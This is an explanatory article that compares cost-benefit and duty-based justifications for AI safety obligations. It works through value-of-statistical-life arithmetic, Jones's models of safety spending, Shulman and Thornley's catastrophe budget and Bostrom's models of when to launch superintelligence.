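# Cost-benefit and duty-based justifications of AI safety obligations

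## What are the two ways of justifying an AI safety obligation?

An AI safety obligation is a requirement to take precautions against harm from artificial intelligence. Precautions include testing a system for dangerous abilities before its release, building in safeguards such as a filter that blocks certain requests, delaying the release, and paying for research into how such systems fail. A developer (the company or laboratory that builds the system) can have this obligation to the people its product may harm. A state can have one to its residents, and can meet it by making rules for developers or by spending public money. Some of these obligations are law, some are promises companies have made about their own conduct, and others exist, if at all, only as moral claims.

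Precautions cost money and can delay a system's benefits, so whoever bears the obligation can fairly ask for a justification. One justification is that the harm avoided is worth more than the precaution costs, which regulators assess with cost-benefit analysis. The other is that people have a claim not to face the harm, however the costs and benefits compare. Philosophers call this kind of justification deontological, from the Greek word for duty. The two justifications often support the same precaution, but they diverge most visibly when a precaution is expensive and the harm is unlikely but very large.

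### Cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis adds up the expected benefits and costs of each option, usually in money, and selects the one with the largest net benefit. In *Incommensurability and cost-benefit analysis*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler explains that analysts usually measure a project's benefits by what its winners would pay to secure it, and its costs by what its losers would require as compensation for accepting it. A person's willingness to pay is the most they would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a risk. American federal agencies have worked under some version of a cost-benefit test since 1981, when President Reagan ordered them to regulate only where the potential benefits outweighed the potential costs.

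A safeguard usually changes the probability of a harm that was not certain to happen, so the analyst needs expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 50 people, the expected number of deaths is 0.05. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), this product of probability and severity entered risk analysis through an influential American study of reactor safety in 1975 and is now the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines. It gives no extra weight to avoiding disasters. By this standard, a 1 in 100,000 chance that 50 people die is half as bad as a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies, and preferring the second risk is a mistake.

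To compare deaths with dollars, analysts use the value of a statistical life (VSL). *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) public guide to the subject, gives an example. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. That reduction would be expected to prevent one death among them, and together they would pay $10 million, which is the VSL. It is a price for many small reductions in risk, and EPA warns against reading it as what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. Economists estimate it from behaviour, such as what people spend on smoke detectors or the extra pay for dangerous jobs.

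Ten million dollars is a round figure for the value of a statistical life in US policy. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the $10 million figure to AI and concludes that avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 to each person. This stretches the method somewhat, because regulators built it for risks well below 1 in 100. The Department of Transportation assumes that willingness to pay grows in proportion to the risk when the risk is low, and gives a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as an example. EPA has in mind reductions of up to 1 in 1,000 a year.

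A precaution that is worth its price may still need to be required because of externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people other than the one who decides. A developer pays the whole price of a safeguard, while strangers would suffer most of the harm from an accident. If the developer counts only its own gains and losses, it will spend less on safety than it would if it counted everyone's. A law that requires the safeguard, or makes the developer pay for the harm, corrects this underspending.

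A policy passes the cost-benefit test when its total benefits exceed its total costs, regardless of who gains and who loses. The rationale is that the winners could in principle compensate the losers, but the test doesn't require them to do so. EPA acknowledges this and treats the test as one input among several, alongside ethical concerns and the distribution of the effects.

### Duties and rights

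A duty-based justification starts from what people owe one another. Its basic unit is the claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), one person has a claim that another do something if, and only if, the other has a duty *to that person* to do it. For example, an employee has a claim against her employer for her wages. Other claims need no contract, such as a child's claim against abuse, which holds against everyone. If there is a claim against dangerous AI, it must be of this second kind, because most of the people an accident could affect have no dealings with the developer.

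When a developer skips a precaution that it owed to someone, it wrongs that person, who then has standing to complain. This is a stronger claim than that the world has become a little worse. The person who is owed a duty can also release the other party from it. A householder who invites a neighbour in waives her claim that he stay off her property, and a person who agrees to a risk may likewise lose the complaint she would otherwise have had. Consent therefore matters in duty-based reasoning in a way that it does not in a sum of costs and benefits.

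Philosophers also distinguish negative rights, which are rights to be left alone, such as a right not to be endangered by a developer, from positive rights to some good or service, such as safety research paid for by the state. Some philosophers doubt that positive rights of this kind can exist before institutions exist to decide who must provide what. Enforcement makes the distinction less sharp, because a right against being endangered gives little protection without inspectors and courts, which somebody has to fund.

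Duty-based and cost-benefit reasoning differ most sharply over constraints. *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) uses "constraint" to mean a moral restriction that may require a person not to bring about the most good. In the standard illustration, a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one and transplanting the organs. Consequentialism holds that only the outcomes of a choice make it right or wrong, and in its simplest form it requires the surgeon to kill the healthy patient, provided that nothing else important follows. Deontology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), holds that some choices are wrong however good their effects. Some deontologists treat the constraint as absolute, while threshold deontologists let it give way when the good at stake exceeds a high threshold, typically the avoidance of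 a catastrophe.

Unlike the surgeon, a developer intends no one's death and will probably cause none. But it does impose risk, meaning that it exposes other people to a chance of harm. Martin Smith (2024) observes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that many philosophers also accept a right against this, but that attempts to spell the right out run into notorious puzzles. The simplest version would forbid any act that raises anyone's risk at all, including driving a car through a town. A workable version has to permit some risks and rule out others.

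### The safeguard example

In a hypothetical case with round numbers, a developer is about to release a system that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a deadly accident. A safeguard that costs $2 billion would reduce the chance to 1 in 20,000. The accident would kill 100,000 people in variant A and 10 million in variant B.

| | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if the accident happens | 100,000 | 10 million |
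| Fall in the probability | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Expected deaths avoided | 5 | 500 |
| Value at a VSL of $10 million | $50 million | $5 billion |
| Cost of the safeguard | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Net benefit | −$1.95 billion | +$3 billion |

On these figures, the safeguard fails the cost-benefit test in variant A and passes it in variant B. The choice of VSL hardly matters. Using $14.2 million raises the benefits to $71 million in variant A and $7.1 billion in variant B without changing either result, and the safeguard would pass in variant A only with a VSL above $400 million. The probability of the accident matters much more. The safeguard would pass in variant A if the initial probability were above 1 in 250, and for a new kind of system it may be hard to distinguish 1 in 250 from 1 in 10,000.

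Someone who reasons from duties instead asks who is exposing whom to risk, whether those exposed have consented, and what precaution each of them can demand. Here a company that expects to profit from the release exposes people who may get nothing from it. Customers may have accepted some of the risk, if they understood it, but bystanders have accepted none. The last question is the hardest, and the answer depends on the theory. Gregory Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, gives safety from serious injury priority over economic efficiency, so people may be entitled to precautions whose costs exceed their benefits. Contractualists ask whether anyone affected could reasonably reject a principle that permits the release.

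The example also raises a difficulty for theories that consider people one at a time. Suppose the accident would kill everyone exposed to it. Each person then faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, and the safeguard halves that chance in both variants. At a VSL of $10 million, the reduction is worth $500 to each person. But fewer people share the cost in variant A, so the safeguard costs $20,000 per exposed person there and $200 in variant B. A woman in variant A could say that her life is in as much danger as it would be in variant B, and ask why she should get less protection because fewer people are in danger with her. A cost-benefit analyst can reply that the same money would save more lives elsewhere. A deontologist must either accept that reply in some form or explain why the woman's claim holds regardless of the numbers. Few deontologists say that numbers never count, since that would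 leave no reason to save five people rather than one.

### What makes an obligation binding, and how to decide

Arguments about AI safety often mix two questions. The first is what makes an obligation binding, which is called its ground. The second is what procedure a developer or an official should follow to act well, which is called a decision method. Answering the first question does not settle the second.

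Consequentialists have from the beginning distinguished what makes an act right from how people should decide what to do. Jeremy Bentham, who proposed a calculus of pleasures and pains, did not expect anyone to work through it before every moral judgement, and Henry Sidgwick held that the standard of right action need not be what people consciously aim at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism compares this to investing, where total return is what makes an investment good, but the best way to get it may be to buy an index fund and stop picking stocks. People who calculate case by case make errors and tend to err in their own favour. For example, a developer estimating the odds of an accident with its own product has an interest in a low number. A consequentialist could therefore support a flat rule, such as no release until an outside tester has approved the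 system, while believing that it binds only because it leads to better results than case-by-case judgement.

People can still use a theory to choose and revise rules even if it implies that they should not apply it directly, so the critics' objection that such a theory defeats itself is weaker than it sounds. Brad Hooker raises a better objection in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*. He agrees that consequentialists should recommend a decision procedure dominated by rules, but he finds it problematic for them to then deny that the rules play any part in what makes an act right. When an official can see that breaking a rule would do more good in a particular case, the rule still forbids what the theory implies is right.

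Deontologists have to distinguish reasonable risks from unreasonable ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk concludes that to do this they will probably need to consider probabilities and the size of the benefits, although neither comes from their own theory. A deontologist can also ask what a safeguard costs without adopting a cost-benefit justification. She may want to know whether the people at risk are asking for something that the developer could fairly refuse.

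Cost-benefit analysis can be a ground or a method, and Adler thinks it fails as a ground. He imagines a factory whose emissions give wealthy people far away a prettier sunset and give its poor neighbours sore lungs. The rich would pay a lot for the sunset, and the neighbours would accept a modest sum because they are poor, so the factory passes the test even though it makes people worse off overall. Adler and Posner (1999), in *Rethinking Cost-Benefit Analysis*, defend it as a method, both as a reasonable way to promote welfare when people's preferences are undistorted and as a check on agencies that might otherwise judge projects badly. Adler has since moved towards measuring well-being directly and giving extra weight to the worse off, according to *A more ethical approach to valuing government policies* (2026), a Duke Law article on his latest book. A thoroughgoing consequentialist can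 therefore reject cost-benefit analysis.

The wording of a safety rule is therefore poor evidence of the reason behind it. A flat ban on releasing a certain kind of system may rest on a forecast about outcomes, and an agency may weigh costs and benefits because it thinks it owes every resident protection and has a limited budget to provide it. Better evidence is what would persuade the rule's defenders to drop it. If they would drop it on proof that it does more harm than good over the long run, the rule rests on consequences. Defenders who would also need the agreement of the people it protects are treating the rule as something owed to those people.

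## How does cost-benefit analysis justify spending on AI safety?

The safeguard example priced a single precaution. A government deciding how much to spend on AI safety overall faces a harder calculation, because nobody knows how much safety another billion dollars would buy. Jones treats the problem as a choice between consuming income and spending it to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. He assumes that developers will build advanced AI in any case. In a 2024 paper, he examined the separate question of whether its benefits would justify the risk.

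### Trading consumption for safety

Jones's model has one person in it, who stands for the whole population. She receives an income y, consumes an amount c and spends the remainder x on safety. At the end of a period, ten years long in the main version, the danger arrives once. With probability δ(x) it kills her and everyone else, and the more she has spent, the lower that probability is. If she survives, she enjoys the rest of her life, which has the value V. She picks the x that maximises

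u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the well-being she gets from consumption, and β scales down later benefits. V includes only her own remaining life because the main version of the model gives future generations no value.

She gains by moving money from consumption to safety for as long as the next dollar does more good there. At the best point, a dollar does equal good in both uses, which gives the first-order condition:

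u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V.

The left side is the well-being she loses by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the fall in the chance of death that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life at stake. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, a little algebra turns the condition into

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests that it is at least 0.01, which means that a 1% larger budget would remove at least one ten-thousandth of the risk. He assumes a 1% risk over the next two decades. He values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at the 2023 American average of $56,000. Multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life in years gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so about 1.8% of GDP should go to safety.

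The 180 makes the answer large. People value their remaining lives at far more than a year's consumption, so even a small fall in the risk of death is worth a noticeable part of their income. Policymakers have decades of evidence for the 180, but Jones supports the 0.01 only by saying that it "seems plausible".

### What moves the answer

Effectiveness and the remaining risk in the formula both change with the amount spent, so Jones has to assume how risk responds to spending before he can solve the model. He assumes in his baseline that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that each further dollar removes less than the one before. To set the steepness of this curve, the baseline also assumes that spending a country's entire annual GDP on safety would remove half of the removable risk.

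With these assumptions, an initial risk of 1% and a VSL of $10 million, the best share comes out at 15.8% of GDP a year. That would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Change to the baseline | Best share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
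| At most 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| At most 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| VSL is $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| VSL is $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| The danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
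| Future people count, in a number equal to the present population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Halving the value of a statistical life (VSL) has the same effect on the budget as halving the risk, because the two affect it only through their product. The best share to spend falls if safety spending is less effective than in the baseline, because it buys too little, but it also falls if spending is more effective, because a smaller budget then achieves most of the possible risk reduction.

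Because he is unsure of all these inputs, Jones also ran a Monte Carlo exercise of 10 million simulations, drawing the initial risk at random from 0 to 2%, the removable share from none to all, and the VSL from $5 million to $15 million. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and exactly zero in 33.1%. When Jones raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the proportion of runs at zero fell to 12.8%. These percentages reflect the ranges he chose and can't be read as the odds that safety spending is worthwhile, because nobody has evidence that every value in a range is equally likely.

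Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar would do more good as consumption. Jones shows that this happens, approximately, when

ξ × T × WTP < 1,

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and WTP is what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, as a fraction of a year's GDP. In the baseline, WTP is 0.6: the removable risk is 0.5%, and a life is worth about 120 years of consumption by the time the danger arrives, after discounting and with ten fewer years left to live. The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If spending were five times less effective, it would be 0.6, and the best budget would be zero. An initial risk of 0.1% would bring it down to 0.3.

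### The bill for ten years

The spending in the baseline result costs more than its benefit is worth. A person earning the model's $56,000 a year who gives up 15.8% of it for ten years pays about $88,000. In return, her risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at a VSL of $10 million. This level of spending can't be optimal, because she would do better to spend nothing.

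The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in Jones's draft of March 2025. The condition he solves includes the full benefit of ten years of spending but only one year of its cost. Including all ten years of cost removes T from the test for zero spending, so the baseline product falls from 3 to 0.3, or to about 0.4 without Jones's approximation. The best budget is then zero unless the initial risk is above about 2.4% or a year's GDP would remove more than about 80% of the removable risk. The simulations and the short formula have the same problem. If the spending is spread over a decade, the formula's 1.8% falls to about 0.18% a year.

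The published version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justifiable in most scenarios. That doesn't follow from the draft's baseline values, though it may follow from higher estimates of the risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The survey didn't ask about the next ten years in particular, but with a 5% risk and the other baseline values, the corrected condition gives a budget of about 8% of GDP a year. The method can therefore still support very large sums, but only for people who already think that the danger is considerable or that money reduces it efficiently.

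Jones also draws on the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans cut economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high. He acknowledges that the analogy is limited, because the pandemic was fairly short and there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. An earlier model by Hall, Jones and Klenow estimated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic. The analogy is also limited because people who stayed home in 2020 lowered their own exposure immediately and understood why, whereas nobody has measured how funding AI safety research affects a taxpayer's risk. The comparison is decent evidence that people will bear heavy costs to avoid a danger of this size, but it isn't evidence that safety spending would avoid it.

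### Pricing a programme

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask whether the benefits of a list of measures exceed its costs, rather than looking for the optimal level of spending. Like Jones, they set aside the value of future generations, in their case for a political reason. Longtermist philosophers argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because so many future people would never live. A government that acted on this premise would have to impose extreme costs on its present citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and in a democracy it would lose their support. Cost-benefit analysis starts from what citizens would themselves pay, so it rarely justifies making them pay much more than is in their interest.

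Their argument begins with published estimates of the chance of catastrophe over a century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these come to about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, or five ninths of humanity, so an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times her chance of dying in a car accident.

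Shulman and Thornley then propose measures against all three dangers, which they estimate would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. They judge that these measures would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would avoid about 181,500 expected deaths in the United States alone. At a VSL of $7 million, the lowest in the Department of Transportation's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit, measured in years of life, would go to Americans alive today. The benefits are more than 20 times the cost on the assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, which include a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points.

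Of the roughly $320 billion itemised, up to $10 billion goes to AI safety and governance, while most of the rest pays for defences against pandemics. A package can pass a cost-benefit test even if one of its parts would fail, so the AI spending needs its own test. On the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion for AI safety would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by about 1 in 65,000.

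This last calculation is a break-even analysis. The analyst starts from a measure's cost and works out how well the measure would have to work to justify it, instead of guessing how well it works and calculating the net benefit. RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a report along these lines in October 2025, on what must be true for efforts to prevent, mitigate and respond to AI risks to justify their costs. Society Speaks (2026), a public discussion site, summarises a study that uses break-even analysis to examine a major national investment in trustworthy AI research under a range of plausible assumptions about risks, benefits and costs.

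The method also gives a clearer test of Jones's claim about 1% of GDP. For the United States, 1% of GDP is about $280 billion a year, or $2.8 trillion over a decade. At a VSL of $10 million, spending that much is justified if it prevents at least 280,000 expected deaths, which means lowering each American's risk of death by about 0.085 percentage points. That is about a twelfth of the risk if the initial risk is 1%, or a sixtieth if it is 5%. Readers with no view on elasticities can probably still judge whether a decade of very well-funded research and regulation would reduce the risk that much.

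Safety spending can also pay for itself without any threat of extinction. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects frequent "normal accidents". The term comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems that have parts interacting in unforeseen ways and no slack for catching errors. Jackson and David Frelinger (2025) sketched AI incidents costing from millions to billions of dollars, by analogy with cyber incidents, industrial accidents and natural disasters. None of these would be a national catastrophe, but enough of them could consume a large part of the gains from AI. Jackson therefore argues that a country or company should aim for the largest net benefit and treat its ability to manage accidents as a competitive strength. This part of the case is easier to check than any claim about extinction because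 evidence on such incidents will accumulate.

### How much risk the money removes

Everything above depends on the effectiveness of safety spending, and there are hardly any data on it. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment. They imagine many worlds that match what we know about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them, which they call a low bar. The thought experiment is a reasonable way to explain what the estimate means, but the estimate is still a judgement.

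Estimates of how much spending would reduce risk differ widely. On Jones's baseline curve, spending $400 billion, about 1.4% of a year's American GDP, would lower each person's risk of death by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate is 0.055 percentage points, eleven times Jones's figure, and their preferred estimate is more than fifty times his. Some gap is to be expected because the two analyses cover different dangers, but this one is wide enough to determine whether a programme passes a cost-benefit test.

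Shulman and Thornley can use the historical record to justify spending on pandemic measures, without forecasting anything unprecedented. Outbreaks as bad as Covid-19 have occurred about once a century, and one estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. AI safety has no such record. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, consulted 24 American experts because the effectiveness of legal and policy measures against AI catastrophes remains uncertain. Expert opinion can rank the options, but it can't replace the missing measurements.

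The shape of the curve relating spending to risk reduction matters as well as its height. Jones calibrates his curve by imagining that a whole year's GDP, some $28 trillion, is spent on safety, which may be a poor guide to what the first few billion would do. Shulman and Thornley expect steeply diminishing returns, partly because the best measures are taken first and partly because each measure leaves less risk for the others to remove. In their example, a disaster with an overall chance of 1% requires two steps, and each of two precautions would halve the chance of one step. Either precaution alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but once one is in place, the other removes only a quarter of a point. If returns fall this quickly, early spending could be excellent value even if 1% of GDP is far too much.

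Actual spending is much nearer the start of the curve. Shulman and Thornley put worldwide spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, but they rely on a 2020 estimate, which is too old to describe current spending. More recent American figures give a sense of scale, although they cover AI research in general. According to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, the federal government invested about $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year. One per cent of GDP is about 85 times that. FAS's *Trust Issues*, an analysis of funding by the US National Science Foundation, puts research on robustness (keeping systems reliable under unusual conditions) at about 6% a year and on interpretability (working out how a system reaches its outputs) at about 2%. Neither source includes what developers spend on the safety of their own systems.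 The case for spending a few billion dollars more therefore needs far weaker assumptions than the case for spending $280 billion a year, which is over two and a half times what American firms invested in all AI in 2024.

### Why developers spend too little

In Jones's model, the person who pays for safety is also the person it protects, so there is no externality. Suppose instead that the developer in variant B of the safeguard example would bear a tenth of the losses from an accident, through damages and lost business. The developer then gets only $500 million of the safeguard's $5 billion benefit. It saves $2 billion by not installing the safeguard, which leaves it $1.5 billion ahead, while other people lose $4.5 billion in expected value. The developer has a financial reason to install the safeguard only if it would bear at least 40% of the losses.

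Making the developer liable for all the harm would not close the gap, because a company can't lose more than it has. Ten million deaths, valued at $10 million each, come to $100 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion would gain at most $50 million from halving a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, which is a fortieth of what the safeguard costs.

Safety research has a similar problem even when no accident is expected, since a developer that discovers how to make systems safer can't easily charge everyone who benefits. ARI, an American advocacy group, calls the slow progress of methods for checking AI systems a market failure that needs help from outside the industry. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warned the US government that commercial incentives alone leave some categories of AI research underfunded. Governments face the same problem, since a country that pays for safety can't easily charge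 the others that benefit. Shulman and Thornley consider a $1 trillion measure that would lower the global risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it would cost the United States more than it is worth to Americans, but a group of countries would gain by sharing the cost.

Developers have some reasons of their own to spend on safety. Jackson argues that those who manage accidents well will outlast competitors who don't, and a company that loses customers after every failure will want fewer failures. But this incentive covers only the company's own losses, so it leaves out harm to bystanders. It also fails for the largest accidents, which the company may not survive to learn from. Competition can also select for overconfidence. As Shulman and Thornley point out, the developer most likely to release a dangerous system is the one that most underestimates the danger, so it may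 skip a safeguard that would be worth the cost even counting only its own losses.

Economists argue that externalities justify state intervention. Jones thinks the work of AI laboratories has "huge externalities" and that without intervention the outcome is almost certainly inefficient, meaning that another arrangement could make some people better off and nobody worse off. He asks whether governments should tax the specialised chips that AI runs on to fund safety research. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) describes giving AI companies the right financial incentives as a government responsibility.

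These are obligations of the state. The economic argument doesn't establish whether the developer has one before any law exists, because it predicts that a company will ignore other people's losses but doesn't address whether doing so is permissible. A consequentialist can add the premise that everyone ought to count everyone's losses, which implies that the developer in variant B should install the safeguard without being required to. In variant A, the expected harm without the safeguard is ten deaths, or $100 million. If a regulator charged the developer that amount, it would pay, skip the $2 billion safeguard and release the system. The charge would correct the externality, but each of the 100,000 people exposed would face the same danger as before, which the argument leaves out.

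## Can cost-benefit analysis justify accepting a large risk of catastrophe?

Jones's model of safety spending leaves out the benefits of AI, but a decision about whether to build or release a system should count them. These benefits could be very large if AI speeds up economic growth or medical research, and the same cost-benefit analysis that supports a large safety budget can then support accepting a substantial chance that everyone dies.

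### Faster growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when a society should use a technology that would make it much richer but might destroy it. The figures below come from the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023). In its main model, adopting the technology kills everyone immediately with probability δ. If people survive, their consumption grows by 10% a year instead of the usual 2%. A planner adds up the well-being of present and future people, with less weight on later years, and adopts the technology if

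U(without AI) < (1 − δ) × U(with AI),

where U is total well-being. The planner therefore accepts any risk below the cut-off

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

The cut-off depends heavily on γ, the number economists use to describe how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling.

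Jones uses the value of a statistical life to find how near people are to the ceiling. At $10 million for someone with 40 years left, a year of life is worth $250,000, about six times the $40,000 he assumes for annual American consumption per person. With γ at 2, a year at today's consumption is worth 6 units, a year at double that consumption is worth 6.5, and a year of infinite consumption is worth only 7. Going from 6 to 7 therefore justifies at most a 1 in 7 chance of death. Ordinary growth would bring people part of the way to the ceiling anyway, which lowers the maximum acceptable risk to 7.1%.

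| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1 or less, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1. His reaction is reasonable, but it uses a judgement about the gamble to help choose γ, which was supposed to determine whether the gamble is worth taking.

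The cut-offs for γ = 2 and γ = 3 rise steeply if AI also halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. Extra years don't lose value as extra consumption does, because each gives people another year to enjoy what they already have. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births. Adding the death rate gives 2% without AI and 1.5% with it, so a steady stream of well-being is worth 50 times its yearly value without AI (1/0.02) and about 67 times with it (1/0.015). A 75% chance of 67 is worth the same as a certain 50, so longer lives alone justify a risk of up to 25%. Faster growth adds a few percentage points.

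The size of the risk matters just as much. In a simpler version of the model, society chooses how many years to run the technology, and every year of use carries a chance of extinction. If γ is 1 and that chance is 1% a year, the best choice is to run it for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a 1 in 3 chance of ending humanity. If the chance is 2% a year, the best choice is not to run it at all. Jones says both percentages are "completely made up".

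He also acknowledges that the planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, whereas many people think extinction is worse. The main model offers only a choice between adopting the technology now and never adopting it, though waiting until it is safer may be better. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) looks at pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind those results, and with the corrected code, some pause was best in certain cases.

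### The surgery comparison

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) arrives at much higher figures in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares launching superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human abilities, to bypass surgery. A patient with severe heart disease faces a small risk of death each day, and that risk adds up. Surgery exposes her to a much larger risk at once, but if she survives she can expect many more years. Bostrom thinks everyone is in a similar position, since about 170,000 people die every day and most people now alive will die within decades. Superintelligence might cure ageing, so going without it is also dangerous.

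He adopts a person-affecting view, which in his paper means counting only the interests of people who already exist. His simplest model offers them a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, they have 40 years left on average. Bostrom gets this by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. With it, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or around 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

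(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%.

Small errors in these inputs don't change the break-even risk much. Bostrom gives a range of 0.05% to 0.08% for the yearly risk of death among healthy young adults, which implies lifespans between 1,250 and 2,000 years and a break-even risk between 96.8% and 98%. The result depends far more on the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33.3%.

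The 97% figure also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as highly as next year. If people discount future years at 3% a year, Bostrom's formulas make 40 years of life expectancy worth about 18 years today and 1,400 years worth about 33. The break-even risk then falls to 44%, even though the gain in life expectancy from superintelligence is unchanged.

### How long to wait

Society could also wait while research makes the technology safer, at the price that some people will die before the launch. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and r the rate at which research lowers the risk of extinction. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that society should launch once the risk has fallen to

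(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

He sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105, and the best time to launch is when the chance of extinction is 18.6%. If research removes half each year, it is best to wait until the chance is 3.4%. With no progress, r is zero and the formula gives 97.1%, as in the simplest model.

Bostrom then adds three refinements. He discounts future years, he supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today, and he lets additional years lose some of their value as a life gets longer. The table adds these one at a time, for research that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year:

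| Model | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| Plus 3% discounting | Launch at once | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 15.8 years |
| Plus a better life after launch | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 6.7 years | Wait 11.1 years |
| Plus diminishing value of extra years | Launch at once | Wait 1.1 years | Wait 8.4 years | Wait 12.5 years |

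In the model with all three refinements, society still launches at a risk of about 20% if it starts from 20% or more.

These models probably exaggerate the harm of waiting. They use an annual death rate of 2.5% before the launch, but 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but it will take decades to reach 2.5%. With a rate of 0.75%, the launch risk given by the formula falls from 18.6% to about 6%, and a society that starts from a 20% risk should wait roughly ten years instead of eight months. The break-even figure of 97.1% stays the same because it depends only on how many years people have left.

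Bostrom expects safety research to progress in a burst once researchers can study a finished system, then to bring diminishing returns. In one scenario, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is five years away and the initial risk is 20%. (He doesn't distinguish sharply between AGI and superintelligence.) The best plan is to pause for about nine months between completing the system and releasing it. If society could also speed up development, the best plan would be to build the system immediately and pause for 1.3 years. He summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety tests improve the plan further if society will act on the results, launching sooner when the system passes and later when it fails.

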